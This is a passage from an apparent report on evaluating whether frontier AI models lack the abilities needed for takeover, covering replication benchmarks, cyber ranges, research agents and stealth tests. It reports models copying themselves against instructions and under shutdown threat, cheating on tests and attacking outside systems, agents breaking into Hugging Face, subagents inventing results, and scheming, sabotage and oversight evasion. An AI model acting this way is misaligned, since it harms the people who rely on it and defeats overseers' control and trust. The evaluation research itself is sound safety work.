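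Pistillo and Stix again use scheming as their example. At the safe end, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it can reason that people have power over it and that their goals differ from its own. Next, it can achieve goals covertly and lie about its capabilities or its goals. After that, it can achieve goals covertly and lie about its goals even under strong oversight. Just before the red line, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing. Pistillo and Stix argue that a model can't see a need to undermine people's oversight unless it can first see that people are able to affect it. They offer the ordering as an illustration and don't claim that it is complete.

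They want developers to tell government AI institutes about each precursor as soon as tests find it, before releasing the model. Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025) goes further and proposes that companies use precursors as tripwires in their safety frameworks, deciding in advance which protective measures each one triggers. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) argues that such tripwires would be finer-grained than existing ones. At the time, OpenAI's framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and observers could reasonably disagree about what that meant.

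Pistillo considers the objection that researchers understand capabilities too poorly to write a good list, and that any list would soon be out of date. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop. He replies that companies could begin with the precursors that experts already agree on, through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and leave formal standards for later. This deals with the delay, but experts can agree on a precursor that turns out to be unnecessary.

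Pistillo and Stix's illustration has this problem. Their thief needs locksmithing to steal the contents of a vault, and locksmithing needs good hand-eye coordination and knowledge of locks. But a thief who has a drill, or an accomplice who knows the combination, doesn't need to pick the lock. Similarly, a precursor belongs on the list of indispensable steps only if the evaluators have looked for other ways to do the job and found none.

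### METR's two precursors to takeover

METR uses a much shorter list. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it focused on two precursors to takeover. One was AI speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly improves AI. The other was rogue replication. METR chose precursors because the abilities needed for takeover itself seemed far off, and it thought either precursor would make takeover significantly more plausible.

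METR's reasoning about the tenfold speed-up shows how to turn a broad capability into a testable one. If researchers spend a tenth of the original working time checking what the AI has written, the work can't go more than ten times as fast, even if the AI writes instantly. METR believes that, in at least some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the original time. A tenfold speed-up would therefore probably require AI to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. Evaluators can test whether a model reliably completes engineering projects without detailed human review.

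METR considers the risk of takeover low if models have neither precursor, but says that other paths may exist. A model might weaken people's ability to prevent a later takeover by sabotaging work at an AI company or at another institution that relies heavily on AI agents. It might manage this without being able to speed up research tenfold or survive on its own. METR had covered sabotage in an earlier evaluation of GPT-5. It left sabotage out this time because it had trouble deciding which kinds to include, and because a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer.

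The two precursors are therefore better as warnings than as a complete list of what takeover requires. METR's 2026 study of rogue deployments inside four AI companies looked at some of the routes the precursors leave out.

### Giving credit for partial progress

Pass-or-fail scoring can hide how close a model is to completing a task, because an agent that does most of the task gets the same score as one that does nothing. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), four simple agents attempted 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, making copies of themselves and adapting to new problems. They completed only the easiest tasks but made some progress on harder ones, which a pass-or-fail score would not show. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their tests could not rule out these abilities in the next generation of models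 unless evaluators also tested those models during training.

Graded milestones record that progress by dividing a task into stages and checking each one. For the server task, the milestones might be renting the server, starting the program, restarting it after a crash, answering a notice from the hosting company and reaching the end of the week. If one model stops at the crash and its successor stops at the notice, both have failed the task, but the developer can see that its models are getting closer to completing it.

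*DataClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing financial data, shows how to score milestones. An AI judge compares the record of an agent's work with a list of expected intermediate results. It accepts any method that produces the right value, to within 1%, in the right context. If the final answer is wrong, the judge looks for the earliest milestone that the agent missed. In a safety test, the ability needed to reach that milestone is the one to watch most closely in the next model.

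The benchmark lets the judge infer that an agent that correctly reached a late milestone also achieved the earlier ones it depends on. This rule needs more care in a safety test, because an agent that answers the hosting company's notice without renting a server may have found free computing elsewhere. In that case, renting a server was not necessary, and the evaluators need to correct their list of milestones.

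Milestones can also support claims about very low success rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a test in which Phuong and colleagues (2024) split a task into four milestones and started the agent at each one, with the earlier work already done. Two Gemini 1.0 models each attempted every milestone ten times and failed every time. Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that a model would complete the whole task in one attempt.

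The low figure comes from multiplying the estimates for the four milestones. If every success rate is equally plausible before testing, the average estimate for one milestone after ten failures is 1 in 12, so the estimated chance of passing all four is 1 in 20,736. The published limit is higher because it is the upper end of a 97.5% interval. By the same method, 40 failed attempts at the whole task would give an upper limit of about 8.6%. Splitting the task into milestones makes the limit more than 200 times lower with the same number of attempts.

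That extra strength depends on treating the four success rates as unrelated. If one faulty tool caused all the failures, repairing it could raise the success rate at every milestone. It also depends on the prepared starting points resembling the situations an agent would reach by itself, which they may not. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues (2024) that estimates based on milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task. The limit also applies only to a single attempt. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 2,700, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 31% chance of at least one success.

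### What "easier" means

People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how hard they would find it, which is a poor guide to what a model can do. METR reported in 2025 that AI agents could solve many coding tasks that take a person an hour, yet made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Most people would find organising the party easier than the coding tasks. A model's failure to organise a party therefore doesn't prove that it would fail at a difficult cyberattack.

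Failure at an easier task proves failure at a harder one only if the harder task includes the easier one. No takeover plan requires running a vending machine, but some require a model to keep track of money and suppliers for weeks. If a model fails at running a vending machine, evaluators should therefore find out why. The failure is relevant to those plans if the model lost track of what it had ordered, but probably has little relevance if it couldn't operate a badly designed shopping website.

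Even when the plan contains the task, the evaluators may have tested a harder version of it. Suppose a model fails the server test because the hosting company's sign-up page has a puzzle that blocks automated programs. In a real attempt, the model could choose another company. The test should therefore give the model every advantage it would have under the plan, including a choice of methods, enough time and the same number of attempts. Evaluators can then add more help than the plan allows. Goemans and colleagues describe tests in which a person gives the agent hints or adjusts its scaffold to find the least help it needs to succeed. A model that fails even with plenty of help is further from being dangerous than one that needs a single hint.

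Sometimes the best available task is not part of the takeover plan. Goemans and colleagues also accept tasks that strongly predict success at an essential step. Evaluators can check a prediction like this by giving many models both the proposed task and a harder but still safe one, then seeing whether any model fails the proposed task but passes the harder one. If none does, the proposed task is a reasonable predictor for similar models. A new training method could still produce a model with different strengths, so evaluators would have to repeat the comparison.

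### Help from people and other models

A model that can't do an essential step may get someone else to do it. Balesni and colleagues point out that a malicious person or another AI system could train a model to carry out a harmful plan that it couldn't have devised itself. They suggest the developer could reply that its security kept anyone from tampering with the training data, that the model couldn't cause harm even after such training, or that safeguards would catch the harmful behaviour. Only the second reply is still an argument from inability, because the others depend on security or safeguards.

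Evaluators can also test the model together with a cooperative helper and see which steps the pair still can't do. They have to decide how much help to assume, much as the cyber template specifies the attacker's skill, money and time. A volunteer who can spend $1,000 would leave the model many steps to do itself, while a government with its own AI researchers and data centres might leave almost none. An inability argument that holds when the helper is a volunteer can therefore fail when the helper is a government.

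Other models raise a similar problem. Suppose one model can plan for months but can't run its own computers, while another can run its own computers but can't plan for months. When tested separately, neither can spread copies of itself outside the company, but together they have both capabilities the table lists for that route. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that separate sandboxes don't necessarily prevent cooperation.

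Evaluators can address this by testing groups of models. A stricter approach that takes less work is to treat a capability as present if any model that could join the plan has it. This standard is demanding because the possible partners include competitors' models and any model whose weights are public.

### Routes that nobody listed

Balesni and colleagues say that researchers have no agreed way to show that a list of threats is complete. They recommend putting substantial resources into searching for threats, involving experts from different fields, and updating the graph as research advances.

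For new kinds of cyberattack, Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer to monitor how people use the system after release, revise the safety case if something unexpected appears, and have an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. They acknowledge that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Responding too late is worse for takeover, because by definition people can't reverse it. Monitoring may catch a failed attempt that reveals a new route, but it can't be the main protection against a successful one.

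Testing abilities that many different routes to takeover need gives some protection against routes that nobody has thought of. A model that can't pursue a plan for months or cope with opponents will probably fail at many of them. This protection has gaps, because some routes might not need such abilities. Altering a successor's training, for example, might take only an afternoon's work.

The evaluators should therefore add an allowance for missing routes to their estimate. If they think there is a 1% chance that the model could use a route they have missed, even perfect tests of the listed routes can't bring the chance of an open route below 1%. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, because the model might never try that route or might fail if it did. But to show that the chance of a catastrophe is as low as the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention, the developer would also need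 evidence that the model is unlikely to try such a route or succeed at it, or a model so weak that a missing route hardly matters.

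## Tasks that test whether a model could run and spread on its own

Since at least 2023, evaluators have tested whether a model could spread copies of itself outside the company that made it. Such a model would need computers to run on. It could rent them, which takes money and an account, or break into somebody else's. Replication tests mostly cover renting and network-attack tests cover breaking in, so evaluators have to consider both results together. A model that can't get past a hosting company's identity check may still be able to break into a badly defended office network and run there.

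### The 2023 tests of GPT-4

Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals, the group that became METR, tested agents built from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. They wanted to know how close these agents were to being able to make money, use it to get computing power, install their own weights and scaffold on new machines, and change strategy when one failed. They didn't test whether the agents could steal their weights from the developer, because they wanted a result that would hold even if somebody had already leaked the weights.

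Replication makes other dangers harder to estimate. Evaluators usually measure what a model can do in one attempt on a fixed budget. If copies of the model were running outside human control, evaluators would also have to consider what thousands or millions of them could do over several years, including improving their own scaffold and training more advanced successors.

Each of the 12 tasks was meant to be easier than replication. They included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a small open model on a rented server, and writing a script that would restart the agent whenever its machine restarted. The two hardest were training an open model to handle longer texts and carrying out a phishing exercise against a student who had agreed to take part. Staff intercepted the phishing emails and played the student's part. They also gave the agents working logins for most tasks, because the agents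 often failed to open accounts and this one weakness would otherwise have determined many of the scores.

Overseers overrode the agents' refusals because they were measuring ability, not willingness. A person then marked each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. The agents often proposed sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but they didn't recover from difficulties. In the phishing exercise, one agent researched a different person with the same name as the student.

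Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate. This conclusion depended on four agents having failed several different tasks, all considerably easier than surviving on the open internet. The statistics alone could not have supported it, because each agent attempted each of the 12 tasks only once, and a single failure is compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate as high as 95%.

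That margin did not extend to the next generation of models, or even to better-trained versions of the same ones. Kinniment and colleagues expected that fine-tuning could make the existing models much better agents, even if the training was unrelated to replication.

### RepliBench

AISI's benchmark RepliBench (2025) has 20 evaluations, which cover obtaining a model's weights, getting computing power, copying the model onto the new machines and keeping it there. In one task the model has to pass the know-your-customer checks that financial companies use to verify identity, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at each task and averages the success rates.

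AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, which sums up two years of government testing, shows success rates rising (*Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

Even so, AISI thought that models were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete several of them in a row without anyone noticing. And while the five best models of the third quarter of 2025 were good at obtaining money and computing power, they struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and keep their access.

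An average can hide this unevenness. Suppose that replication has four stages. A model that succeeds at each stage 60% of the time completes all four in about 13% of attempts. A model with success rates of 90%, 90%, 40% and 20% has the same average but completes all four in only about 6%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the stages are independent. A developer making an inability argument should therefore report each stage separately and rely on the model's failures at the stages it can't avoid.

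AISI's scores may also be too low, because it often can't fine-tune the models it tests and doesn't always build a special scaffold or use as much computing power as might help. So a low RepliBench score obtained without fine-tuning would not be enough for an inability argument.

### Copying without instructions to copy

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test of whether a model would copy itself when nobody had told it to. An agent runs an online service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines under shared management software. The service is the agent itself. The researchers tell the agent to keep the service's workload at a healthy level and give it an operations manual. They don't mention copying, but the obvious remedy for an overloaded service is to start more instances of it, which here means copying the agent.

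Each model had ten trials. The researchers recorded a replication if the agent launched at least one new working copy, and over-scaling if it launched more copies than the task needed. Ten of the 21 model configurations replicated in every trial, and three never did. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated every time, but Qwen launched too many copies in all ten trials and Claude in none.

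A follow-up by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, turns these counts into a risk score:

$$\text{risk} = R \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,O + \tfrac{1}{2}\,N\right)$$

Here *R* is the share of trials in which the model replicated, *O* is the share in which it made more copies than necessary, and *N* is the total number of copies, rescaled to between 0 and 1. In this setting, Qwen-2.5-72B scored 1.00 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.05. Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the 21 models they tested had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

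The Shanghai agents had an easier task than the agents in RepliBench, where the best models of 2025 still struggled to copy themselves onto new machines. The Shanghai agents already had a cluster, a manual and, where necessary, administrator rights, and they could launch a copy with a standard command. They didn't have to earn money, pass an identity check or hide from anyone. For commercial models such as Claude, the researchers didn't have the weights and reached the model through its developer's online service, so a new "copy" was presumably another instance of the agent software calling the same outside model. If the developer had switched that model off, every copy would have stopped.

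The two groups also measured different things. RepliBench tests whether a model can replicate when told to, whereas the Shanghai experiments mainly test whether it shows restraint. This helps explain another apparent disagreement. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark with graded levels for replication and persistence, cites earlier work in which more capable models passed more replication milestones. Shanghai AI Lab found no simple relation between capability and risk. Models of middling ability did worst on its combined score, while the Claude models were both capable and restrained.

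Only the replication rate is relevant to an inability argument. The test is so easy that a high rate is weak evidence that a model could survive outside it, but failure is more informative. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, never launched a copy in ten trials, even though it was given the machines and instructions. It would probably do no better if it had to find the machines itself, although a better scaffold might improve its results.

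When the researchers told agents not to consume any of the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in two of ten trials, down from nine without that instruction. When they added that an agent that failed its task would be shut down and replaced, it replicated in three. Shanghai AI Lab interprets this as a sign that survival pressure makes the model more willing to break the rule, but a difference of one trial in ten could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 never over-scaled, yet it replicated in every trial despite the instruction not to use resources. The task could hardly be done without using them, so the model may have been resolving a contradiction in its instructions.

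Shanghai AI Lab places models in a green zone if they are suitable for routine use and a yellow zone if they need stronger protections. In the summary of its report, the lab puts most models in the green zone for self-replication and some reasoning models in the yellow, but in the section on self-replication it puts AI agents in general in the yellow zone. Both labels describe how models behave on a cluster they already control, so a developer should not cite a green label as evidence that its model couldn't replicate elsewhere.

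### Whether a developer can still claim that its model can't replicate

In 2025, a developer could have reasonably argued that its model was too weak to run and spread on its own by pointing to models' failures on the later stages of RepliBench. By December 2026, those scores were more than a year old and came from models much weaker than the latest ones, so they can't show that a leading model from that time would also fail.

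METR found that agents could not keep a sizeable rogue deployment going against a determined company. This supports a narrower claim, and METR expected even that to weaken within months. The developer of a leading model would now need new tests in which the model fails to copy itself and persist, even after fine-tuning and with generous help at the earlier stages. It would also need evidence about the other way a model could get computers, by breaking into them.

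### The 32-step network

A model could attack networks to get computing power without paying for it, or to steal the weights of a stronger model and run it. A takeover does not require either, because a wealthy supporter could provide the computers and some powerful models are free to download. A model that fails at network attacks therefore lacks one way of getting computers, but evaluators still have to test the others.

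AISI uses two kinds of test, the first of which is a set of short capture-the-flag challenges. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. These challenges test skills one at a time, while a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines.

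The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack safely. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with four sections and about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI records how many steps the model completes and whether it finishes the attack. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

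In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of The Last Ones. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, in three attempts out of ten. In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished six times out of ten. It was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times. These results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

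The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small samples, gives about a 37% chance that two equally able models would differ by at least that much. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. But which version was better hardly matters for an inability argument, because both finished the range.

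Failures need more careful interpretation, because a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The cause of the failures also matters. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI declined to conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI also found that models kept making progress up to the 100-million-token limit and expected them to go further with more tokens, so a failure at that limit may be due to too few tokens rather than a lack of ability.

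By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On average, both nearly completed the whole attack. The range could still separate weak models from strong ones, but it had little room left to separate the strongest from each other.

### The hardened network

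AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no attack route planted by its designers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a US security company, SpecterOps, helped build the range and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The model starts with a goal and administrative control of the research part of the network, and it gets no further guidance.

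Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. The table lists the number of runs, taken from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, beside the earlier results.

| Range | Model | AISI's report (2026) | Runs that reached the goal |
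|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed runs |
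| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, even a poor attacker could afford many attempts. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. The runs therefore show what the models can do once they are partly inside the network, but not whether they could have got that far themselves. AISI plans to correct the mistake and to test starts from outside and inside the network separately.

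### What a simulated network leaves out

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the range is easier to attack than a well-defended company. A model that fails there would probably also fail against a real security team, although a model that succeeds might fail against one too. This makes the range useful for an inability argument, which requires tasks so easy that failing them is evidence that a model lacks the capability.

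Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff and no AI system responding to the attack. AISI had also switched off one built-in Windows protection for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He said they also don't provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

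That caution is reasonable for a company worried about its own network. But a developer making an inability argument has to show that its model would fail, and a lack of evidence that the model can evade a security team doesn't show that it can't. OpenAI's agents had also already broken into a real company, Hugging Face, in July.

Other omissions make a range harder than the real world. Zero Energy is small and tidy, with no staff to deceive and none of the old, half-forgotten systems found on most company networks. Haigh noted that it may be more secure than many real networks. A model looking for computers to run on could try thousands of organisations and break into the weakest. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but a few months earlier it had the best score on The Last Ones. A developer that looked only at the harder range would have judged it incapable of attacks that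 it could nearly complete on a weaker network.

Researchers can make a cyber range more realistic by adding defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI agents strengthen the network, watch for intruders and respond to them during the attack. These defenders reduced the attackers' success rate to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario. Attackers and defenders can use the same underlying models, which the paper presents as an advantage because the test then stays difficult as models improve. For an inability argument this is a drawback, because the success rate can stay low while the attacker becomes far more dangerous to anyone with older defences. Evaluators who want to detect that change should keep the defence fixed from one model to the next.

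Models may also succeed by cheating. AISI found that five leading models broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on its cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If a model looks up an answer online, its score overstates its skill. But some of the models attacked systems outside the test, and succeeding at that is evidence of the ability evaluators are trying to rule out. Evaluators should therefore examine each run that involved cheating before discarding it.

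### Which developers can still point to failure

The makers of the strongest models can no longer claim that their models fail at network attack. OpenAI, for example, places GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, which the company's *Path to Astra* defines partly by novel attacks on hardened targets.

For now, developers of weaker models can still claim inability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of models whose weights anyone can download. The best of them, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Evaluators could find out by starting the model just beyond the step where it stalled. If it then continued easily, the claim of inability would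 depend on that one step, and a small improvement or a hint from a person might overturn it.

The claim also wouldn't stay true for long. AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in these skills. If that gap held, an open model could, in the first half of 2027, match GPT-6 Astra's performance from September 2026. The open model's developer would have to test it before publishing the weights.

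For the strongest models, the remaining question is whether they could keep the computers they took. The Zero Energy runs ended when the model gained control, usually within a day or two. A model spreading copies of itself would have to keep machines for months while their owners tried to remove it. Evaluators could test this by giving the model control of part of a sealed network, then having a competent security team try to remove it over several weeks. The team should use the same methods against each new model. If the team removed a model every time, even after the model had been fine-tuned and given several chances to adapt, its developer would have some evidence that it couldn't keep machines against defenders of that standard.

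## Tasks that test research, concealment, persuasion and help with weapons

A model that can't keep a server running might still help someone build a weapon, or speed up the research that produces a more dangerous successor. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, lists six abilities that developers might need to prepare for in advance:

- advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
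- helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- raising such a state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services
- dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it

He chose them by five criteria. The ability must have a plausible way to cause harm. Protections against it must be hard to build, since developers can adopt cheap and quick ones right away. The possible damage must be very large, meaning a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The ability should also be one that might appear fairly soon, and its description must be precise enough to guide the design of a test.

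For that last purpose, Karnofsky introduces "limit evals", the hardest tests that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so. To test the first ability on the list, evaluators would have the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that succeeded might still lack the dangerous ability, but evaluators would have no practical way to show that, so the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has it. Evaluators can then choose cheaper proxy tasks that a model must be able to do in order to pass the limit eval.

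Karnofsky calls the list a sketch and doesn't analyse any of the six abilities in depth. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's cyber ranges already test much of what the two hacking abilities involve. Karnofsky mentions evasion of oversight only among further possibilities, not among the six, but concealment matters a great deal for takeover because people can usually stop a plan they notice early.

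### AI research

If a model could do AI research, a finding that it was too weak for takeover might soon be out of date. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that each leading research team had at most a few hundred people. A model that could replace them might provide the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers, and its successors could gain the missing abilities before anyone had tested for them. His tripwire is a model that can do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or one that by any means makes AI progress dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024.

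METR's RE-Bench tests part of this work. It has seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, each with a time limit, and lets evaluators compare agents with human experts. Software scores the results, so evaluators can repeat the test cheaply on every new model. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind says that Gemini 3 Pro did better than the company's earlier models, especially on an experiment with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. Its total score was still substantially below the company's alert threshold.

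A model that fails at well-defined problems like these is unlikely to be able to run a research programme. Success is harder to interpret, because someone has already chosen the question and decided how to measure the answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the rest of the job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the people who wrote those papers to grade the results, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

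One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect changes in tabular data that would make a model unreliable. Each agent, built from Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the open web. The authors helped set these budgets.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The researchers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after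 five. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that what it had failed to find didn't exist.

Two failures are weak evidence, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The way the agents failed is more informative. An AI reviewer built into the set-up never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they had the time and money to start again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw many of the same failings, although this agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

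A developer could justifiably cite these results as evidence that these models could not carry out original research without people. Most experts interviewed for AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* also named the lack of original insight as a major shortcoming, even though the interviewees were largely people who believe that scaling up language models will be enough to reach human-level AI.

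There are several reasons to be cautious about this claim. Nobody fine-tuned the agents for research, and a better scaffold could probably reduce some of their mistakes, such as losing track of the budget. Their judgment might also improve quickly if AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because developers could use the reviewers' verdicts to train better research agents. The experiment can't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

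The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon undergo runaway self-improvement. The team did record its collaborators' predictions beforehand. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so the rejections were not very surprising. They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

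That engineering result matters more for catastrophic risk than the rejections do, because METR's argument about a tenfold speed-up, described earlier, depends on whether AI can do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, so their work still needed checking, but the main agent caught every case. Research might speed up a great deal even if no agent had an original idea, since people could keep choosing the questions while agents did most of the other work.

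The strongest models may also be better than the ones in the experiment. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model, and they note that Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so a test of that version wouldn't support an inability argument. This makes evidence from inside the companies important, such as Anthropic's staff survey (discussed in "What to do when tests no longer rule danger out").

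### Concealment

An AI system working inside a company could do lasting damage by writing flawed code, distorting research or giving bad advice on important decisions. Google DeepMind calls these code sabotage, research sabotage and decision sabotage. It thinks that to cause severe harm in these ways, a model needs basic situational awareness, which is the ability to reason about itself and its surroundings, and enough stealth to get around oversight as well as the best humans can.

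If severe harm from a scheming model has to come through sabotage, and sabotage requires both stealth and situational awareness, then a model that lacks either ability can't cause severe harm by scheming. A 2025 paper by DeepMind researchers made this argument and introduced five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the stealth tests by name. Judging by their names, they involve covering one's tracks, sabotaging a decision, breaking rules strategically, working out the pattern of oversight and evading a classifier, which is software that sorts acceptable behaviour from unacceptable.

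In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro passed three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. (DeepMind's report mentions five stealth tests but gives a score out of four.) DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the company's critical level for this danger. DeepMind called the approach exploratory and had not yet tied the results to an explicit rule about acceptable risk.

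Scores for later models are harder to compare. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next model in the series, came out in February 2026. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains on its tests of AI research and misalignment without giving details, and said the model was too inconsistent to qualify for a higher level. Inconsistency is somewhat reassuring about stealth, because a single mistake may expose a plan, but only if someone notices the mistake and acts on it.

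Google DeepMind has since made the argument part of its formal rules. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, adds a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, meant to catch significant risks before they become severe. A model below all the company's levels is acceptable because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. A model that reaches the tracked level may still be acceptable if DeepMind judges it very unlikely to have the tendencies needed to cause such harm. DeepMind is then predicting how the model will behave rather than arguing from inability.

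The weakest premise is that sabotage requires stealth as good as the best humans'. How much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people are watching, and it needs very little when nobody is. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not especially well hidden, but OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring software on those evaluations.

A model's failure on a stealth test therefore shows only that it would probably be caught by oversight at least as good as the test's. This argument relies partly on safeguards, so it fails wherever the developer turns them off. A developer that uses it should state which oversight it assumes and confirm that this oversight covers every place where the model works, including training runs and evaluations.

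Tests of situational awareness and stealth also help evaluators judge whether a model's other failures are real. A model needs much the same abilities to sandbag convincingly, so evaluators can put more trust in those failures if it truly lacks them.

Other companies have used the same kind of claim. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on its models being weak at deception on complex tasks. But the company conceded that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of those abilities, which is a serious weakness in an inability argument.

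Developers also measure how often models misbehave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in as much as 8% when the software running the scenarios was set up to provoke them. These low rates are evidence about tendency, so a model that behaved well in 97% of scenarios may still have been able to misbehave in all of them. It may also have recognised that it was being tested, a problem covered in the next section.

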